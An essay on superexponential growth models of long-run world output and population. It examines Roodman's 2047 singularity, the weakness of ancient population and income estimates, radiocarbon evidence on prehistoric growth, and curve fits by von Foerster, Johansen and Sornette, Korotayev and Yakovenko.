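# Superexponential growth models and long-run world economic history: how well they fit and what the fit shows

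## What superexponential growth means

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Estimates of world output show this pattern over very long periods. Output took more than six thousand years to double from its level in 10,000 BCE, about eleven hundred years to double from its level in 1 CE, and nineteen years to double from its level in 2000. These figures come from the series in David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which he assembled at the funder then called Open Philanthropy. A short equation, in which the growth rate depends only on the size of the economy, fits the series closely across twelve thousand years and, when extended into the future, gives infinite output within decades.

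In a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman plots the series on scales that make the equation a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. Extended past the present, the line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, almost seven times the output of 2019. It reaches $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and becomes infinite in 2047. Nobody takes the infinite value literally, but it is hard to decide how much else to discard, since the same equation produces both the good fit and the impossible forecast.

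### The growth equation

Exponential growth is the natural starting point. If y is the size of the economy and t is time, the economy grows exponentially when

dy/dt = s y

Here dy/dt is the amount the economy adds per year and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s, regardless of the economy's size. An economy growing at 3% a year therefore keeps doubling about every 23 years.

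The superexponential version has one more parameter:

dy/dt = s y^(1+B)

Dividing by y now gives a growth rate of s y^B. The exponent B, the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. Growth is exponential when B = 0 and superexponential when B is above 0. With B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, which means that a doubling in size raises the growth rate by 46%, for example from 1% a year to 1.46%.

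A positive B implies that interaction between people makes a larger economy grow faster. Suppose two islands of equal size each grow at 1% a year with no contact between them. Their combined output also grows at 1%, so exponential growth requires no interaction between the islands. Under the superexponential equation, joining the islands into a single economy doubles its size and therefore raises its growth rate. The islanders must interact in some way to cause this increase, such as by copying each other's inventions.

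The equation has an exact solution:

y = (sB(tc − t))^(−1/B)

The new symbol tc is a date that depends on s, B and the economy's initial size. As t approaches tc, the quantity in brackets shrinks to zero and, because the exponent is negative, y goes to infinity. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity, and Roodman calls reaching it "explosion". Taking logarithms of the solution explains the straight line in Roodman's chart. The logarithm of output, plotted against the logarithm of the time remaining until tc, is a line with slope −1/B.

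Rearranging the solution gives a handy rule for the time remaining:

tc − t = 1/(B × current growth rate)

Under this rule, a quantity can become infinite in a finite time. Each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2^B and divides the time left before the economy becomes infinite by the same factor. With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125, and the infinite series of doublings takes 2,000 years in total. With B = 0.55 and the same first doubling, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last, and the total is about 3,150 years.

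| Doubling | B = 0 (exponential) | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2nd | 1,000 | 683 | 500 |
| 3rd | 1,000 | 467 | 250 |
| 4th | 1,000 | 319 | 125 |
| 10th | 1,000 | 32 | 2 |
| All doublings together | no limit | about 3,150 | 2,000 |

A smaller B delays the singularity but doesn't remove it. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that a singularity occurs whenever the growth rate rises with any positive power of size. With B = 0.1 and the same first doubling, size becomes infinite after about 15,000 years.

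The rule also converts the present growth rate into a date for infinity. The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At that rate, infinity is about 59 years away if B = 0.55 and 32 years away if B = 1. Both dates are later than the 2047 in Roodman's chart because the world economy is growing more slowly than his curve implies. For infinity to arrive 28 years after 2019, where his data end, the economy would have had to be growing by 6 or 7% a year in 2019, but it grew by 2.9%. A curve can therefore stay close to the level of output over thousands of years and still be wrong by a factor of two about the growth rate at the end.

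Some forms of superexponential growth never reach infinity. One example is growth at a rate proportional to the logarithm of size. Each doubling then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in the equation above it multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. Suppose such an economy starts at a size of 2 units in year 0 and first doubles after 1,000 years. It has doubled 3 times by year 2,000, 7 times by year 3,000, and 1,023 times by year 10,000. Its size is then enormous but finite, and it remains finite at every later date. A model of population and technology that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988 has solutions of this kind, as Roodman notes. Acceleration in the historical record therefore does not by itself imply a singularity. That depends on exactly how the growth rate rises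 with size, which is much harder to determine from uncertain data.

### Output, people and ideas

Researchers in this field usually measure the size of the world economy by gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for prices. GWP equals population times average output per person. Roodman's series, in 1990 dollars, starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

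Until about 1800, nearly all growth in gross world product (GWP) came from population growth. In Roodman's series, population rose about 260-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820 (eight doublings), while income per person rose about 1.8-fold (less than one doubling). Income appears this steady partly because Roodman uses $400, an estimate of bare subsistence, for 10,000 BCE and everything earlier. A curve fitted to GWP in the distant past is therefore largely fitted to population.

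Economists explain the long stagnation of incomes with a Malthusian equilibrium, in which extra output leads to more people, so income per person stays near subsistence. Suppose farmers adopt a better plough. Harvests rise, and for a while everyone eats more. More children survive, the population grows, and each family works a smaller share of the same land. Income per person falls back towards its old level, and the lasting effect of the plough is a larger population. Under these conditions, population is a rough measure of technology, meaning knowledge of how to turn inputs into output.

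Technology and population can drive each other's growth. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, which leads to more people, who have more ideas. More people produce more ideas partly because a larger population contains more individuals who might discover something. The loop also depends on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. One farmer's use of a field keeps others from using it, but any number of farmers can use crop rotation. A single good idea is therefore worth more to a larger economy.

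This loop explains why B might be positive, but does not show that it is. A larger savings balance also earns more interest, but it grows only exponentially because the interest rate stays the same. For growth to be superexponential, a larger economy has to improve its technology at a faster percentage rate, which depends on how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If the difficulty rises fast enough to offset the growing number of people looking for ideas, B falls to zero. Roodman argues that standard growth theory favours acceleration once its models include investment in technology.

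The link in the loop from output to population has also changed. Through most of history, extra output led to more people. In the demographic transition, which most countries have entered or completed, death rates fell first, then birth rates, and population growth stopped rising with income. Since 1820, world population has grown about 7-fold and income per person about 14-fold. If the loop still operates, it must now depend more on schooling, research budgets and equipment than on the number of people.

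### Three separate questions

The historical evidence bears on three different claims, and a person can consistently accept one and doubt the others, though discussions often treat the evidence as something to accept or reject as a whole.

Growth accelerated if B in the equation is above 0. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tests what it calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output until the twentieth century. Strictly, this means B = 1. Roodman objected, in a comment on the essay, that evidence against B = 1 doesn't settle whether growth accelerated, because growth with a B of 0.55 still accelerates and still ends in a singularity. This is mathematically correct, but the value of B still affects the predicted date of the singularity, and sources differ on that value. AI Impacts' *Historical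 economic growth trends* describes growth rates as rising roughly linearly with the size of the economy, which would put B near 1.

**Did it accelerate smoothly, under one rule?** Growth in world output could have sped up in a few jumps, with the adoption of farming and again with industry, and stayed fairly steady in between. Over a long enough period, those jumps would look like smooth acceleration. If a single equation has governed growth all along, the economy's current size and growth rate help forecast the next few decades. If growth came in jumps, the record contains only two or three of them, and whether another is coming depends on what caused them. In the same comment, Roodman accepts that the accelerations may well have been episodic. The statistical model behind the 2047 date assigns a low probability to the output the world had reached by 1820, as one would expect if the industrial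 revolution was a break with earlier growth.

**Does the rule still hold?** Even an equation that fit the years from 10,000 BCE to 1950 perfectly might not hold today, and recent figures give reason to doubt that this one does. In Roodman's series, world output took 15 years to double from its 1950 level. By 2000 output was seven times larger than in 1950, and with B = 0.55 the next doubling should have taken about 5 years, but it took 19. The break is even clearer for population. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated in 1960 that the number of people would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) noted, with the actual population far below their curve.

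The rule was bound to fail before the singularity, since no real economy can produce infinite output. Johansen and Sornette treat a singularity as an idealisation, a sign that a system is approaching a change of regime. Slower growth since the middle of the twentieth century could be the new regime, or it could be another lull like those in earlier centuries. Roodman thinks it is hard to tell a permanent slowdown from a century-long pause, and seventy years of data are a small part of a twelve-thousand-year record.

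## Where the figures for ancient population and output come from

Most of that twelve-thousand-year record consists of guesses that scholars made in the twentieth century. Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and spread during the nineteenth. For earlier dates, researchers estimate population, estimate or assume output per person, and multiply the two. Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is the product of 4 million people, an estimate from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and an assumed $400 per person. An error in either number causes a proportional error in the output figure.

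### Population figures and their common ancestry

For dates before 10,000 BCE, nearly everyone uses three population estimates that Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey multiplied a density by an area, using 0.012 people per square kilometre and 85 million square kilometres for 300,000 BCE. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) called these estimates "forty year old speculations" and preferred newer ones. Roodman checked the newer ones and found a probable error in one of them. The paper it comes from gives a population of half a million, but the density and area in that paper multiply to 9.65 million. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them.

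The main source for population figures from 10,000 BCE onward is the atlas by McEvedy and Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) worked out how they reached their totals. They took figures for recent dates from censuses. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they gave populations back to 400 BCE. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900. Between 1 and 1000 CE, 35% of the countries in the atlas grow by the same percentage. They based other estimates on their judgment of what kind of economy a place had and how many people it could feed, so using those estimates as evidence about the economy is circular. In an interview with Long Now, Guinnane said that regressions on such figures return the assumptions McEvedy and Jones began with. McEvedy and Jones were open about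 their methods and acknowledged that they had occasionally made figures up.

Their total for 1 CE matters most for the question of acceleration, because a low total makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it. Theirs was 100 million below the accepted figure for 1000 CE, and they defended it by saying it fitted better on the exponential curve that, in their view, everyone agreed on. One of the few figures that could reveal a change in the ancient growth rate therefore partly reflects their idea of what the curve should look like.

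Later researchers built on this atlas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) used it for 10,000 BCE to 1900 and added Deevey's numbers for earlier dates. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates start in 1 CE, relied on it heavily for the years before 1500. HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers use, also relies on it heavily. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023) describes HYDE as essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones, apart from better figures for recent decades and some regional additions. McEvedy and Jones themselves relied on older work, especially estimates that Russell published in 1948.

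| Series | Starts in | Source of its ancient figures |
|---|---|---|
| Deevey (1960) | 1 million BCE | Densities multiplied by inhabited area |
| McEvedy and Jones (1978) | 10,000 BCE | Earlier estimates and their own guesses |
| Kremer (1993) | 1 million BCE | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones |
| Maddison (2001) | 1 CE | Mostly McEvedy and Jones before 1500 |
| HYDE 3.2 (2017) | 10,000 BCE | McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and others |
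| Roodman (2020) | 1 million BCE | Deevey, McEvedy and Jones, Maddison's incomes |

Because of this copying, published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, as Roodman notes. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), De Long remarks that this agreement doesn't make the estimates correct. He found one outlier, Blaxter's estimate for 5000 BCE, which is about eight times the others.

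Where scholars have re-examined the evidence, the figures have changed considerably. Guinnane finds that Maddison changed 23% of the atlas's country figures for 1000 CE and 40% of those for 1500. Maddison doubled the population estimate for Peru in 1000 and more than doubled the one for the present-day United States in 1500. Early twentieth-century estimates of North America's population before European contact ranged from 1.2 to 18 million, and later work has only narrowed the range to 1.2 to 6.1 million.

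### Income before 1820

Maddison estimated average world income at $467 in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 dollars. Roodman takes these values and the $400 for 10,000 BCE as fixed points and fills the gaps by assuming that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, if population went from 4 to 170 million, the rule amounts to

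income = $400 × (population / 4 million)^0.041

For 1000 BCE, with 50 million people, it gives an income of about $444 per person and a gross world product of about $22 billion. Output over these ten millennia is then a constant times population raised to the power 1.041, so the output series adds no information to the population series except the assumed incomes at the two ends.

The rule also goes wrong when population falls. Historians believe that European incomes rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. In Roodman's series, world income per person drops from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population dropped. Roodman acknowledges the problem. It hardly matters over millennia, but it makes the series unreliable for any single century.

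De Long had extended income estimates back to 1 million BCE by a different method. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. De Long interpreted this as the Malthusian link between food and births, and used it to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population growth. This method gives an income of about $340 per person for a world with almost no population growth.

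Roodman rejects this adjustment because it takes a relationship from the period when the world was leaving the Malthusian equilibrium and applies it to the period when the equilibrium held. It also predicted Maddison's later estimates badly. De Long's method has income per person rising strongly from 1 to 1000 CE and only slightly from 1000 to 1500, whereas Maddison has it falling and then rising. In addition, any error in the population series enters De Long's output figures twice, once through the number of people and again through their income.

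De Long's other adjustment is for new goods. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices, without accounting for the fact that nobody in 1800 could buy antibiotics or a telephone at any price. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of income since then by an extra factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words. In his tables, world output grows 59-fold between 1800 and 2000 without this adjustment and 234-fold with it. Roodman leaves it out because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, by an amount he can't measure, and correcting only the last two centuries would exaggerate the acceleration. Newberry, comparing the available series, also prefers De Long's version without the adjustment for new goods, but he accepts the backward extension that Roodman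 discards.

### How large the errors could be

HYDE gives error bands for its population figures. Roodman reports them as ±1% for 2000 and later, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE, with linear interpolation between these dates. HYDE doesn't give the probability that the true value lies within a band. For a population of 170 million in 1 CE, the band runs from about 43 million to 298 million. For 10,000 BCE, it runs from zero to 8 million.

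An error in the level of population matters less than an error in its growth rate, because every superexponential model is a claim about growth rates. The series Kremer assembled, in the form that De Long printed, implies these rates:

| Period | World population (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.058% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
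| 1–1000 CE | 170 to 265 | 0.044% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.094% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.59% |

Growth speeds up over the whole span, though with a marked slowdown after 1 CE. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, argues that the earliest figures in the table are close to worthless. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. In those figures, population rises about thirtyfold, which is roughly five of the eight doublings before 1820.

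The growth rates before and after 1 CE are also fragile because both depend on the population estimate for that date. With 170 million people in 1 CE, population grew by 0.037% a year over the preceding ten millennia and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, so growth appears to have accelerated. If the true number was 1.5 times higher, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed down. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, summarising Garfinkel's case in a comment on the essay, singles out this sensitivity and adds that the real error could easily be larger. An error of a factor of 1.5 is well inside HYDE's band. If the estimate is instead 1.5 times too high, and the true number was 113 million, growth accelerated more than the standard series shows.

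Garfinkel is more confident that a lot of growth took place between 1500 and 1800, but he doubts that anyone knows the shape of the growth curve. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas may also have caused a one-time increase in population that was unrelated to the size of the economy. Attempts to measure that increase rely on the same bad data. Nunn and Qian (2011) estimated that the potato raised Old World populations after 1750. When Guinnane re-ran their main regression without the African countries whose figures they had split out of regional totals, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

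### Garfinkel's archaeological series and Christiano's reply

Garfinkel also used radiocarbon dates, which economists had hardly used before. Archaeologists have dated many thousands of pieces of charcoal, bone and other remains this way. More people leave more remains, so the number of dated items from each century is a rough index of a region's population. Garfinkel looked at published graphs of these counts for several regions, including China. Many show a short burst of rapid growth, which the archaeologists usually link to the start of intensive farming there, often followed by a long flat or falling stretch. Averaged over the few thousand years around a burst, growth was about as fast as in the standard figures for 1 to 1500 CE. He concluded that the best-grounded data are at least weakly in tension with the theory that growth rates rise in proportion to size. He read these patterns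 off the graphs without statistical analysis, and he saw about a one-in-three chance that the series don't help at all in choosing between the theories.

Christiano accepts that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use. He thinks discarding them removes one data point for continuous acceleration, the apparent speeding up after 1 CE, and one of the main points against it, that growth in those centuries was slower than a smooth curve would have predicted. He thinks changes within the period from 10,000 BCE to 1500 CE make up about a sixth of the total evidence, because the millennia before farming and the centuries after 1500 each count for as much as that whole period.

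He backs this with arithmetic. Suppose population had doubled between 1 and 1500 CE, which is less than the standard figures say. The same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 100. If population had instead grown fivefold between 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth, which nobody believes. The argument is strong with the fivefold figure but weak with the twofold one, because the standard series has population growing about 42-fold before 1 CE, and errors in the data could almost account for the difference between 42 and 100.

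Christiano distrusts the radiocarbon graphs. When people take up farming, they also change what they build, burn and throw away, so the amount of datable material per person may change at the same time. He partly exempts the Chinese series, the only one he would expect to be informative alone, and thinks it fits continuous acceleration well enough after averaging over time and allowing for noise. He concedes that finding zero growth before farming, rather than slow growth, would count against his view.

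### Radiocarbon studies of growth before and after farming

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, provide the most direct measurement of growth before farming. They collected 7,986 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging, and dropped 86 with very large errors. Each radiocarbon date is a spread of possible calendar years, so they added up the remaining 7,900 spreads to get a curve of activity over time. They then corrected the curve for the loss of older remains, which tend to decay or wash away. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the curve rises by 0.041% a year, give or take 0.003 points, or a doubling about every 1,700 years. Studies of early farmers in Europe had found about the same rate.

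This supports Christiano on one point, since forager numbers did grow, though slowly, but it favours Garfinkel on acceleration. At 0.041% a year, the population of Wyoming and Colorado grew about eighteenfold over those seven thousand years. If its growth rate had increased with population size with a B of 0.55, the rate would have risen nearly fivefold, and an exponential curve would have fitted badly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Roodman's B describes the whole world's output, and a thinly populated region of foragers may have had few inventions to share. The population also fluctuated around the trend, at times growing or shrinking over a century at more than ten times the long-run rate.

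Zahid and colleagues present the HYDE group's estimates as an independent check on their method. These estimates show growth of 0.03% to 0.05% a year on every continent from 12,000 to 2,000 years ago. They are independent of radiocarbon but derive largely from McEvedy and Jones, so the match adds little support for the method. Bettinger (2016), an archaeologist, accepts the study's result and its central comparison between foragers and farmers in a commentary titled *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*.

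Other archaeologists do find a brief jump in growth at the start of farming. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* uses cemeteries instead of radiocarbon to measure growth. A growing population has many children, so a high share of young skeletons suggests growth. That share is flat among European foragers, rises for about 720 years after farming reaches a region, and then stays fairly level for nearly a thousand years. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) reports that population in the central Mediterranean climbed steeply when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked some 600 years later.

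These results are compatible with a long-run average of 0.04%, because a boom of seven centuries followed by a standstill or a decline can disappear in an average over several thousand years. The booms also came at different times in different regions. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024) dates the main upward shift to about 10,440 years ago in the Middle East, 6,390 in Europe, 5,700 in East Asia and 4,500 in South America, with the rise in each place beginning at least a thousand years earlier. Sudden jumps in separate regions can add up to a world total that rises quite smoothly.

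Newer evidence from China shows the same unevenness. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (2024) reviews counts of Neolithic settlements in the north, which grow nearly exponentially overall. Radiocarbon dates from part of the Central Plains give a rougher path, with growth from 6000 to 5600 BCE, decline from about 5400 to 4400, rapid growth from 3500 to 3000, another decline from about 2800 to 2300, and renewed growth from about 2000. A researcher could fit either a smooth accelerating curve or a series of separate booms to this path, depending mostly on how much noise they allowed.

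Christiano's distrust of the method has some support among specialists. *Culture process and the interpretation of radiocarbon data* argues that as a society becomes more complex, each person uses more energy, so the number of dated remains can rise or fall partly independently of population. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, note that growth rates from archaeology are orders of magnitude below those recorded among living foragers. They attribute the gap to an archaeological record too coarse to show individual booms and crashes, which leaves only a low average rate. This is the less serious problem for models of growth over millennia, because they are meant to explain long-run averages. Changes in the number of remains per person are more serious, because they could make population growth appear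 to accelerate when it didn't, or hide a real acceleration.

### Newer estimates of income and productivity

Research on incomes has improved the record mainly for individual countries. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023), which continues Maddison's work, covers 169 countries up to 2022. For 13 of them, it includes income estimates for centuries before the Industrial Revolution, according to the centre's announcement, *The Maddison Project* (2024). Coverage is strong from 1280 for France, which Roodman uses to track the most productive economies, because documents such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral list wages and prices.

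The world total for ancient dates has changed much less. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, still combines the 2023 release with Maddison's 2010 database to cover the years from 1 CE. Estimates of income in the distant past also depend on which year's prices researchers use to compare countries. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, the paper behind the 2023 release, examines the biases that come with different years, including 1990, the base year for Roodman's series.

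The best evidence on when productivity began to rise comes from England. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a misleading guide to productivity because they rose when plague killed workers and fell again as the population recovered, so the economists separate the effect of population on wages from the effect of productivity. They find no productivity growth before about 1600, modest growth for the next two centuries, and much faster growth from the early nineteenth century. Productivity may have been rising in other regions before 1600, but nobody has comparable estimates for the world.

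### Which accelerations survive the errors

To see how wrong the population figures would have to be for growth to have been exponential, suppose the world's population grew at a constant 0.041% a year, the same rate as in Wyoming and Colorado. It would have risen from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 230 million in 1 CE, well within HYDE's range, and 425 million in 1500. This path differs greatly from the standard series only at earlier dates. It gives about 30 million people in 5000 BCE, against the usual 5 million, and about 150 million in 1000 BCE, against 50 million. Garfinkel traces the standard figures for those dates to one paragraph, and Blaxter's outlying estimate for 5000 BCE is, if anything, higher than 30 million. The case for acceleration between the start of farming and 1500 therefore depends on numbers that almost nobody defends as measurements.

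The evidence that population growth sped up at some point between 1500 and 1800 is much stronger. If the population had grown at one constant rate from 10,000 BCE until 1800, when it was about 900 million, it would have been about 780 million in 1500. That is nearly twice the standard estimate, and HYDE's uncertainty range for 1500 is only about 31% either way. The figures are too rough to show whether growth sped up steadily or within a few decades, and they provide little evidence on whether it was already speeding up before 1500.

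For the period before 10,000 BCE there are only three guesses of world population, and they support only the conclusion that average growth was extremely slow. World income figures before 1 CE are assumed, and there are only a handful of estimates between then and 1820. The data on both population and income are good enough to give meaningful growth rates over a few decades only from the nineteenth century onward, which is also when the link between income and population growth broke down.

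## Curves fitted to population and output over time

The simplest test for superexponential growth is to fit a curve to estimates of population or output at various dates. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) did this for two thousand years of world population, starting from an argument about cooperation.

Among most animals, crowding slows growth because more individuals compete for the same food. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly and then level off. People can communicate, however, and so can form coalitions. In the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature, and more people make a stronger player. The growth rate should then rise with population, and the engineers wrote it as

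growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

where N is the number of people, and a and k are constants to estimate from data. The exponent 1/k is the scale effect B. The coalition argument is a reason to expect a positive B, but it gives no value for it.

The engineers collected 24 population estimates, mostly from encyclopedias, almanacs and demographic studies, and discarded any that seemed to copy the others. They then chose the constants by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared deviations from the curve. The result was

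N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date and 0.009 on the exponent. An exponent of 0.990 means a B of 1.01, so this is hyperbolic growth in the strict sense. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. For 1960 the formula gives 2.8 billion people, against an actual 3 billion. For the year 1 it gives about 95 million, while the standard series has 170 million and Johansen and Sornette put the figure at about 300 million.

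Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne, given the equation and the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their paper doesn't include the calculations. If the claim were right, it would be better evidence than the fit itself, because the curve would give roughly the same date even when fitted without the later data. Kremer's population series allows a rough check, since two figures are enough to determine a hyperbola.

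| Dates | Population (millions) | Year when the hyperbola through both reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 5000 BCE | 4 and 5 | about 15,000 CE |
| 5000 and 1000 BCE | 5 and 50 | about 560 BCE |
| 1000 BCE and 1 CE | 50 and 170 | about 420 CE |
| 1 and 1000 CE | 170 and 265 | 2788 |
| 1000 and 1500 | 265 and 425 | 2328 |
| 1500 and 1800 | 425 and 900 | 2068 |
| 1800 and 1900 | 900 and 1,625 | 2024 |

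Napoleon could have forecast when population would become infinite about as accurately as the engineers claimed. Charlemagne would have forecast 2788, some 760 years too late, and a Roman in 1 CE would have expected infinite population within about four centuries. The ancient population estimates are too poor for these errors to refute the claim. Lowering the estimate for 1 CE from 170 million to 134 million, well inside HYDE's error band, moves Charlemagne's date to within a few years of 2026.

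### Other equations, other dates

Later researchers fitted similar curves and got very different dates. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, used Maddison's estimates for 1 to 1973 CE to fit a simple hyperbola, in which size is proportional to 1/(tc − t), and a quadratic one, in which it is proportional to 1/(tc − t)², so B is 0.5.

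| Quantity | B | Year of infinity | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 2014 | 99.91% |
| Population | 0.5 | 2065 | 99.63% |
| Output | 1 | 1987 | 99.56% |
| Output | 0.5 | 2005 | 99.86% |

They prefer the simple hyperbola for population and the quadratic one for output. In their model, income above subsistence rises in proportion to population, so the world's total surplus rises with population squared. This would reconcile hyperbolic population growth with the lower B of about 0.55 that Roodman finds for output. But in the model, population and output also reach infinity together, while the two preferred curves do so nine years apart. Every curve in the table explains more than 99.5% of the variation, yet the dates at which they reach infinity span 78 years, so a high R² is little help in choosing among them.

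One objection to the coalition argument is that people in Tasmania or Hawaii had no contact with most of humanity before 1500. Korotayev replies in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* that by the end of the first millennium BCE the great majority of people lived in one connected system, through which crops, livestock and inventions spread over centuries. This is plausible, but he also treats the hyperbolic curve as evidence that the connections existed. The argument is partly circular, because he expects a hyperbola on the basis of those same connections.

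The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza altered the hyperbola so that population levels off instead of becoming infinite. In his formula, the number of people added each year peaks at the date when the original hyperbola becomes infinite. He first dated that peak to 2007 and later moved it to 2000, after the actual peak had passed.

Johansen and Sornette extended the method to De Long's output series and to stock indices, including the Dow Jones from 1790. They concluded that population and the economy share a critical date of 2052, plus or minus 10 years. They got this date from superexponential curves with an added wave, whose cycles shorten as the singularity approaches, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. For population since year 0, their plain curve becomes infinite in 2078, with a B of about 0.53. Adding the wave moved that date to 2056 and cut the typical deviation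 to about a quarter of its former size. The curve with the wave has seven constants, and the series had 18 or 19 points.

The margin of 10 years comes from refitting the curve after adding or dropping a few points at either end. The fitted date moved later with newer data, from 2034 with data up to 1970 to 2043 with data up to 1980 and 2056 with data up to 1998. Adding a point for October 1999, when world population reached six billion, moved it to 2062. Johansen and Sornette treated the 2034 result as a discrepancy and based their range on the others. The margin therefore measures the spread among data sets that share nearly all their points.

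The agreement between population and the economy is also weaker than a single date suggests. For world output, Johansen and Sornette picked 2040, 2050 and 2060 in advance instead of estimating a date, and found that the points lay roughly on a straight line each time. They treated the logarithm of output as the quantity that becomes infinite. For the Dow Jones, the best fit gave 2053, but four other acceptable fits gave 2007, 2009, 2046 and 2067. They had already rejected most of the fits because the constants fell outside a range based partly on earlier stock market crashes.

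Both men had also co-written *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data* (Huang, Johansen and colleagues, 1999), which shows that pure noise can produce waves of this kind when the points are spread evenly in logarithmic time and the analyst smooths a short record or subtracts a trend from it. This effect accounted for almost all the waves in 27 sequences of earthquake aftershocks. The most likely false wave completes about one and a half cycles over the record, whereas the wave in the population fit completes about three and a half, so this result weakens the case for the 2052 date but does not rule it out.

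### A break around 1700

The physicist Victor Yakovenko avoids the need to guess a date before drawing the chart. If N = C/(tc − t), then

1/N = (tc − t)/C

which is a straight line that falls to zero at tc. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plots the inverse of population against time, using HYDE's estimates up to 1799 and better data afterwards. After 1800 the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 they lie on a different line, about a quarter as steep.

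He describes both periods with one equation:

growth rate = (1/T) × (1 + N/M)

Here N is the population, T is a length of time, and M is a fixed population size. Growth is nearly exponential, at a rate of 1/T, while N is far below M, and nearly hyperbolic once N is far above M. For the years before 1700, the best fit has T = 2,800 years and M = 390 million. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population was so far below 390 million that it grew almost exponentially, at about 0.04% a year. The growth rate then rose to about 0.09% a year by the late seventeenth century. If population had stayed on this curve, it would be about 800 million today and would become infinite in 3130.

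Around 1693, with 580 million people alive, the constants change to T = 593 years and M = 443 million. The growth rate jumps to about 0.39% a year, and the curve soon becomes indistinguishable from a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The date is early for that explanation, since Thomas Newcomen's steam engine first pumped water from mines in 1712.

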